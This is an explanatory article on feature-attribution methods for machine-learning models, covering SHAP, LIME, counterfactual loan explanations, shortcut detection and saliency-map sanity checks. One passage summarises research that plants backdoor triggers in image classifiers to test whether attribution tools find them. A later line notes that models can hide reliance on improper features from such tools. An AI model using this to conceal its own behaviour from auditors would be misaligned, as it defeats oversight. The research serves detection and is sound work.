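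The theorem treats the applicant's problem as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "slightly more income raises the score" and "slightly more income lowers it". Call "raises" the null hypothesis. A user applies some rule that takes the attribution and either accepts or rejects the null, possibly with an element of chance. The rule's specificity is its probability of correctly accepting the null, taken for whichever "raises" model it handles worst. Its sensitivity is its probability of correctly rejecting the null, taken for whichever "lowers" model it handles worst. Then for any complete and linear method and any rule,

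specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Models A and B have the same attribution, so the rule must reject the null with the same probability, p, for both. B is a "raises" model, so specificity is at most 1 − p. A is a "lowers" model, so sensitivity is at most p, and the two add up to at most 1. A person who ignores the attribution and rejects the null on a coin flip gets 0.5 for each, a total of exactly 1. Bilodeau and colleagues say in a poster that every model a rule gets right has an equally simple counterpart that it gets wrong.

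The theorem holds only if some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about, and a single training example outside it is enough. The family of possible models must also include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. If the user already knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and SHAP or Integrated Gradients will give the right direction.

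The result is also about the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but does not show that attributions are misleading for most models people would train. Training on real data might produce far more models like B than like A, in which case a positive score would be decent evidence that more income helps.

Bilodeau and colleagues try to meet this objection with a family of curves too simple for the theorem to cover, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves whenever the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. This condition is not sufficient, because two baselines that meet it can give very different results. With n = 2, the sign is wrong for about 31% of curves if the baseline is split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, but for only about 2% if the baseline is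 0.8 alone. Average performance can therefore be bad or quite good depending on the baseline, so the experiments are better evidence about models in use than these curves are.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, varying only the random starting point, and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. The methods were SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three that focus on the model's behaviour near the input: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input.

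To find the right answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each example and moved one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. One task was recourse, or finding a change that would improve the person's outcome. For this task, the question was only whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did. The user's rule was to answer yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold, and the researchers tried 40 thresholds.

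The other task was to identify spurious features, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. The researchers measured whether changing a feature made the output vary more than it did for 80% of a comparison set, and whether the size of the attribution revealed this. This tests how much the model responds to a feature, not whether the feature is spurious. A model ought to respond strongly to some features, so a person still has to judge which ones are improper.

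SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

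The local methods had an advantage because both tasks involved small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also suspect that the networks trained on tabular data had learned fairly simple functions, which would make gradients a good guide. A user can't know beforehand whether a particular network is simple enough. The experiments are still strong evidence against reading SHAP scores as advice, since they used ordinary networks that were not designed to make the methods fail.

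This is consistent with the usual defence of SHAP, that its scores explain a difference from a baseline. But a lender encourages the wrong conclusion if it shows an applicant "income: +0.80" without explaining that the score is relative to a baseline.

### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model on enough changed inputs to find out. Three more runs would be enough to reverse the advice to the refused applicant.

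| Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | 0.90 | Approve |
| £55,000 | 0.85 | Approve |
| £60,000 (actual) | 0.80 | Refuse |
| £65,000 | 0.75 | Refuse |

They also prove how well random checks work for the spurious-feature task. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature. The user samples n values of the feature within a distance δ and looks for a change in output of size ε. Such a test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1, and its sensitivity is

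1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a feature that moves by up to 5% and an output change of 1%, the term in brackets is 0.6, so five runs give a sensitivity of about 92%. If ten features can change together, a sensitivity over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so brute force suits a question about income and debt much better than one about every pixel in a photograph.

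The applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so someone with access has to run it. The results describe only the model. They don't show whether the applicant could change their income without changing anything else, or whether the lender will still be using the same model next year.

### Counterfactual explanations

A lender can turn such a search into an explanation by reporting the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find the change, a program looks for an altered application x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

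λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output for x′ is from the output the applicant needs, y′. The second part, d, measures how far x′ is from the real application, x. The program increases λ, the weight on the first part, until the output is close enough to y′.

This explanation has advantages over a list of scores. Anyone with access to the model can check it with a single run. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the explanation reports the model's actual output for a changed input, so the reader doesn't have to infer it. It also reveals little about the rest of the model, which helps lenders protect trade secrets. The EU Court of Justice has suggested that this kind of information could be enough.

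But which change is "smallest" depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose each £1,000 of debt that our applicant repays adds 0.02 to the score. Then repaying £2,500 would bring it to 0.85, and so would earning £5,000 less. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by £15,000 and debts by £5,000, the income change has a size of 0.33 and the debt change has a size of 0.5. The program would therefore report that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £55,000. This is terrible advice for the applicant, but it is true of the model and could alert an auditor to a strange pattern.

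A program can exclude changes that the applicant could not or would not make, but someone has to decide which ones those are, and the features in a model don't correspond neatly to actions. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out that changing one feature can change others. An applicant who takes a better-paid job will have a higher income but less time in their current job, and together these changes could lower the score.

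The lender also chooses which counterfactual to report. If moving to another postcode would also have reversed the refusal, the lender could mention only the debt. The applicant would get accurate and practical advice but no sign that the model used their neighbourhood. Someone who suspects discrimination would need to see the postcode counterfactual.

### Similar applicants, opposite advice

People often want explanations to be robust, meaning that a small change in the input should not cause a large change in the explanation. But robustness can conflict with giving useful advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no single attribution method can in general be both robust and recourse sensitive. They call a method recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a change that would help whenever one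 is within reach.

The conflict can arise with a single feature. Suppose another lender offers subsidised loans to people earning up to £20,000 and standard loans to people earning at least £40,000, with nothing in between, and that applicants could change their income by at most £12,000. A useful score for income must be negative for someone on £21,000, who can qualify only by earning less, and positive for someone on £39,000, who can qualify only by earning more. A robust score can't jump from negative to positive, so it must pass through zero at some income in between. An applicant with that income would get no direction from the score, even though they could qualify for at least one type of loan.

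Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their proof also covers counterfactual explanations, since a reported change points in a direction too. Near the middle of the income gap between the two loans, one applicant might learn that they should earn less and another, with an income only £100 higher, that they should earn more. The two letters would look arbitrary side by side, but both would be correct, so robustness is the better property to give up here. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest allowing an explanation to contain several attributions. An applicant on £30,000 could then learn that they would qualify for one loan by earning £10,000 less and for the other by earning £10,000 more.

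## A wolf classifier that relied on snow

A refused loan applicant needs to know which way to change a feature, but a developer checking a new model for faults may only need to know whether the model used something it shouldn't have, such as the snow behind an animal. Snow is a shortcut feature if it correlates with the right answer in the training photographs but has no proper bearing on it. A model that relies on snow can do well on test photographs from the same collection, where the shortcut still works, and then fail on photographs where it doesn't. Accuracy on those test photographs won't reveal this fault, so feature attribution has its best chance to be useful here.

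### How LIME scores a photograph

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME works with any classifier because it only needs to run the model, not look inside it. To explain the output for a photograph, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's outputs from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each patch's coefficient is its score.

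In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the photograph, f is the model, z is an altered copy of the photograph, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible in that copy. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complicated formulas, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of patches with a score.

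Suppose a photograph of a husky has only two patches, the animal and the snow, and the model outputs the probability that the animal is a wolf.

| Visible patches | Model's output | Weight | Fitted formula's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and animal | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Snow only | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Animal only | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The best-fitting formula is 0.20 + 0.64 × snow + 0.04 × animal, so LIME attributes the "wolf" output almost entirely to the snow. The fit isn't perfect because the animal raises the output by 0.10 when the snow is visible and lowers it by 0.08 when it isn't, but a linear formula can include only one score for the animal. The fitted score of 0.04 is a compromise between these two effects.

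Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They also noted that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", for example, no selection of patches will explain why, because the whole picture is sepia.

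### Random samples and grey patches

LIME usually can't run the model on every possible copy, so it draws a random sample, as some SHAP software does. The sample can affect the scores. In the toy example, if the sample leaves out one of the four copies, the formula fits the other three exactly.

| Copy missing from the sample | Snow score | Animal score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither patch visible | 0.70 | 0.10 |
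| Snow only | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Animal only | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The snow gets a large score every time, but the animal's score changes sign. Real runs use thousands of copies, so the scores are steadier, though small scores can still change from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant copies little weight, but Sengupta and colleagues describe it as sensitive to sampling noise and unstable under small changes to the input.

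The copies are another source of instability. As in deletion tests, the model may be responding to how odd a husky looks with grey holes in it. The shade of grey can matter too. Suppose the hidden patches were a paler grey that the model partly treated as snow, and its outputs for the two copies without visible snow rose from 0.20 and 0.28 to 0.60 and 0.68. The snow's score would drop from 0.64 to 0.24, even though the model and the photograph were the same.

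### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME helps people notice a shortcut. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

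The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

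| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, and the explanations probably caused most of it. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may have helped as well. Nearly half the students had already thought of the snow. The experiment also did not include a good classifier, so it did not test whether highlighted snow would make people distrust a model that worked properly.

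The same paper describes a classifier with a shortcut that nobody planted. It sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and was right about 94% of the time on test posts. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy on websites about the two subjects was only 57.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME explanations to online workers with no expertise in machine learning, who marked irrelevant words for deletion. Classifiers retrained without those words did better on the websites, which is good evidence that the explanations had revealed a real fault.

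### Tags on horses and letters on X-rays

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs widely used to compare image classifiers. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the model's output, dividing it among the parts of each layer until every pixel has a share. For a photograph of a horse, a neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the heatmap for an older type of classifier highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source.

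About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenge nor its participants noticed this for many years. The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to understand questions but had learned to rely on the questioners' facial expressions, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

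The heatmap led Lapuschkin and colleagues to suspect that the older classifier relied on the tag, so they tested this by editing the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs made the older classifier's "horse" output much weaker but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse". This result would be convincing on its own, but nobody would have thought to run the test without the heatmap.

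DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did something similar with chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks in the same way as several recently published COVID-19 detectors, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive X-rays from negative ones. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations.

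On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. The drop suggested that they relied on shortcuts but did not show which ones. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the laterality markers between positive and negative X-rays, and the predictions moved in the expected direction. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so editing the X-rays could not by itself explain the whole result. The researchers also warn against relying only on tests at other hospitals, since some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex, could work there too.

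### Highlighted marks that the model ignores

A highlighted tag, like the one in the horse photographs, does not necessarily mean the model relies on the tag. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether highlighting indicates reliance, using a faint watermark and 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some models with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, some with it on half of each, and some with no watermarks.

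The first group of models did learn the shortcut. Given one dog photograph and one cat photograph, they ranked the two correctly 92% of the time when the watermark appeared mostly on dog photographs, but only 79% of the time when it was equally common on both. Models trained with the watermark on half the photographs of each animal scored 89% in both tests. A faithful heatmap should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly for the first group.

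That did not happen with any of the five attribution methods, which included layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings that had exposed the horse tag. When a watermark was present, pixels in its area got about twice the average importance, regardless of how the model had been trained. The watermark's presence explained 42% to 72% of the variation in those pixels' importance. The model's training, in which the watermark appeared either mainly on dogs or equally often on both animals, explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model, produced similar pictures.

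Clark and colleagues' results mean that a heatmap can highlight a tag simply because it is conspicuous. They don't overturn the finding about the horses, which the Ferrari test established independently. Clark and colleagues also did not test LIME.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had already found many such false alarms. They trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, confirmed that they did by adding the tag to other images, and compared heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, plain-gradient heatmaps scored 0.65 for bone-age models that relied on the tag and 0.56 for normal models. Among dog-breed models, the normal ones scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for those that relied on the tag.

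*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. In one experiment, a small patch was added to a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set. As the patch became more common, the model misclassified more photographs of ships with the same patch, and the paper's attribution method placed more of its highlighted pixels inside the patch. The method starts by finding the training photographs most responsible for a mistake, so it uses information that an ordinary heatmap lacks.

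### Sixteen methods and a blank map

An attribution method can also fail to highlight a mark that the model uses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this by planting triggers, small pictures that cause a particular wrong answer. For example, they added a smiley emoji to a few training photographs and labelled them "bullfrog". Adding the emoji to a new photograph then made the network output "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

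Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods on photographs containing triggers. The ideal map had a value of 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. They first measured the average difference between each method's map and the ideal one and found that 15 of the 16 methods usually did worse than a blank map of zeros. The exception was occlusion, which covers one area of the photograph at a time and records how much the output changes.

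Casper warned that a heatmap can be useful even if it scores worse than a blank map, because a person could spot the trigger even if the heatmap highlighted only part of it or also highlighted other areas. For example, the trigger covered about 8% of the pixels in the training photographs, and with a trigger of that size, a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A map with the full value of 1 on the trigger and a faint 0.1 everywhere else would have a slightly higher error, about 0.09, even though it would make the trigger obvious. Beating the blank map is also a weak standard, since Casper noted that a method could do so by highlighting a single correct pixel and nothing else.

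The published paper uses a fairer measure, the correlation between each map and the ideal one, and compares the methods with an edge detector. Occlusion was still the only method that consistently did better than the edge detector, though LIME and four others did modestly better on average. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

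Results also depend on the task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps of models that detect AI-generated images. It limits this conclusion to that task because several attribution methods have beaten a random baseline on photographs of objects.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all of these tests, the image contained the shortcut and the researchers knew where to look. A developer may have neither advantage. If only some images carry a hospital tag, the heatmap for an untagged image can't highlight the tag and may look sensible. Delzer and Bender (2026) therefore argue in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that individual heatmaps can't show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts.

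Adebayo and colleagues studied this problem with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who weren't warned about shortcuts gave a model that relied on one a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. A warning didn't help the SmoothGrad users, whose median rating was still 3.

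The shortcut in the wolf experiment was much easier to spot than some others. Snow is familiar, and both mistakes in the ten photographs pointed to it. When Adebayo and colleagues used a blurred background as the shortcut, none of the attribution methods they tested reliably indicated it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives the example of networks that can tell a patient's sex and race from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that make this possible. Even if a heatmap highlighted the right area, the person looking at it might not recognise the shortcut.

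*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective against unsuspected shortcuts. The measurements by Adebayo and colleagues are consistent with this. For bone-age X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for models that relied on the tag and models that didn't, so the shortcut had some effect on the heatmaps even when the tag was absent. But a developer with only one model can't make this comparison.

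One alternative is to compare many heatmaps from the same model. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. It detected the horse tags again, although nobody had programmed it to look for them. It also revealed that the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses, recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps themselves, and they confirmed it by changing the padding. Delzer and Bender found that the grouping program worked less well when features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

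*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests another way to use many explanations, for models that take both an image and text. The method measures how much each output depends on the image and how much on the text, then flags inputs whose balance is unusual. In one dataset, a planted mark raised the average share attributed to the image from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms on the inputs tested. It can detect a shortcut that nobody has identified beforehand, but only if the shortcut shifts the balance between image and text.

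All of this assumes an honest developer, because people can build models that rely on an improper feature without methods such as LIME and SHAP revealing it.

Once someone has identified a shortcut, explanations can help remove it. Delzer and Bender compared several ways of correcting image classifiers and found that those using explanations generally worked better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training data so that the shortcut no longer correlates with the right answer.

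## Image heatmaps that survive randomising the network

Some heatmaps highlight a watermark whether or not the model relies on it, which raises the question of how much a heatmap depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the heatmaps again. Two popular methods produced almost the same heatmaps as before, even though the network could no longer classify anything.

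### Four ways to make a heatmap

An image classifier outputs a score for each class, such as "wolf" or "husky". The simplest heatmap colours each pixel by its gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the score for the class. A program finds the gradients for all the pixels at once by working backward through the network, one layer at a time.

A feature can matter even if its gradient is zero. If f(x) = min(x, 1), then at x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This is called saturation. A network can saturate in the same way if a photograph contains so much evidence of a wolf that slightly more or less fur doesn't change the score.

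Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline, x̄, to the real image. The score for pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The baseline is usually a black image, and α goes from 0 to 1 as the black image brightens into the photograph. For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the input's distance from the baseline, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. Such scores explain the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so they can mislead a refused loan applicant about what to change.

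Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass by replacing any negative gradient that reaches a ReLU with zero. This makes the pictures sharper, but it can assign importance to pixels that have none. Suppose a pixel feeds two active ReLUs, and brightening the pixel raises the class score by 3 through one and lowers it by 3 through the other. The pixel has no effect on the score, and its plain gradient is 3 − 3 = 0. Guided Backpropagation discards the −3 and gives the pixel an importance of 3.

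Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer contains a set of small grids, called feature maps, which record where in the image the network has detected various patterns. Grad-CAM weights each grid Aᵏ by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets any negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

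Suppose one grid detects pointed ears and has a weight of 2, while another detects collars and has a weight of −1. A location with an ear activity of 3 and a collar activity of 1 scores 6 − 1 = 5. A location with only a collar scores 0, because negative totals are set to 0. The program then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph, which makes the heatmap blurry. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the heatmap by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map.

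### The randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change when the weights do. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on photographs from ImageNet, in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the layer that receives the pixels. After each stage they compared the new heatmaps with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothes.

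In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the heatmaps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the true labels.

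| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered highlights |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted most of the digit |

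Guided Grad-CAM's heatmaps also hardly changed when the weights were randomised. The paper concludes that methods that fail these tests can't help with tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging it. For example, if a heatmap stays the same after the model is retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

### Why an outline looks right

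Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model. An edge detector would outline a bird in a photo whatever the network had recognised. A viewer who already believes that the network recognised the bird can therefore mistake a similar outline in the heatmap for confirmation.

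Even a random network can produce a heatmap that shows edges, as the paper demonstrates with a one-layer network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform patch of sky, either all nine are active or none are, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some are active and others are not, so with almost any filter, trained or not, the gradient is different and the edge shows up in the heatmap.

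Integrated Gradients heatmaps show outlines for a different reason. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline the heatmap is partly a copy of the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients and could still make out the image.

### Signs, black pixels and noise

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied to an early version of the experiment in *A Note About*. They blamed the method's apparent failure on how the researchers had processed the scores. The researchers had removed the signs before comparing heatmaps, so a pixel that counted strongly for a class looked the same as one that counted strongly against it. The comparison used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order and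 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

They had also included the black background, which makes up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the network does. These shared zeros alone give two otherwise unrelated heatmaps a correlation of about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero. When they removed the signs but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

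Sundararajan and Taly got 0.424, almost the same as the 0.4, by multiplying the digit images by random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image, not the network. Their reply is therefore a better defence of the scores than of the pictures, and they agree that people look at the pictures.

The results also depend on how similarity is measured. One measure in the original experiment, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM, which the experiment counted as passing, had SSIM scores close to those of the two methods it counted as failing. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that random noise gets close to the best possible result on this measure, because two samples of noise have nothing in common. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every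 time would pass easily. Plain gradients in deep networks look much like noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by averaging each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise was a real but fairly small bias. They also proposed a test that measures how much more complex a heatmap becomes when the whole network is random, which avoids pairwise comparison.

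### Layers and tasks

Binder and colleagues, some of whom helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, also argue that a faithful heatmap should partly survive the test. The test randomises layers from the output downward, so the early layers stay intact for most of it. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can make the lake matter, so its score should be low both before and after the later layers are randomised. In one network with skip connections, which carry information around a layer, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals. These points are convincing for the early stages of the test, but they don't explain why a heatmap would survive once every layer is random.

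The task may explain that, because an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so heatmaps of a trained network and a random one could both correctly highlight it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. They added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. They also pasted together pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one.

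These examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. It is still unsafe to rely on for ordinary photographs, because a developer can't tell whether an outline reflects what the network learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the redesigned test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed it.

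### Recent versions of the test

Researchers still use the test, often with these objections in mind. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that diagnoses diseases from leaf photographs, using 40 images of apple leaves. The numbers are Spearman correlations with the original heatmaps.

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
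| Classifier and last five blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the randomisation test. SmoothGrad's heatmaps also pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's, so a farmer would probably find them more convincing, even though they depended less on what the classifier had learned. However, Grad-CAM takes its weights directly from the classifier's gradients, so randomising the classifier was bound to disrupt it. Part of the difference may come from which layers each method uses.

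The similarity measure can still determine the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical-image classifier with a built-in heatmap. After full randomisation, the heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, where 1 means the two maps have identical proportions. But the maps shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps with only positive values nearly always have a high cosine similarity. For example, the four-patch maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) score 0.98, though they rank the patches in opposite order.

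Results for single images are even less settled. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the test on 565 photographs and measured how much each heatmap changed. The changes in a photograph's gradient and relevance-propagation heatmaps were at most weakly correlated, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.30.

Other kinds of explanation can also look sensible for a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, including probes, which are small classifiers trained to find a concept in a network's internal activity. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, but calls this "a low bar".

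Passing the test can't prove that an explanation is faithful. A program that used the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because it would produce a completely different heatmap for every network, but its heatmaps would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore describes the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. Calling them necessary also needs some care, since a faithful heatmap may correctly change only a little when the network is randomised.

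### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test checks the heatmap against the trained network. It removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how fast the class score falls. *Playing the Network Backward* divides an image into 96 equal batches of colour values and replaces them with the image's average, one batch at a time. The result is the area under the curve of scores, and a lower number is better because it means the score fell faster.

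| Heatmap | Scores during deletion | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.63 |

Heatmap A does better because removing its highest-ranked pixels lowers the model's score more. An insertion test instead starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the model's score should rise quickly if the heatmap is good.

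Deletion and randomisation tests can disagree badly. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they replaced image patches with blurred ones, but worse when they randomised the network. Both results could be right, because most good classifiers respond to the main object in a photograph. Removing that object's outline will usually lower the classifier's score, even if the heatmap would show the same outline for any network.

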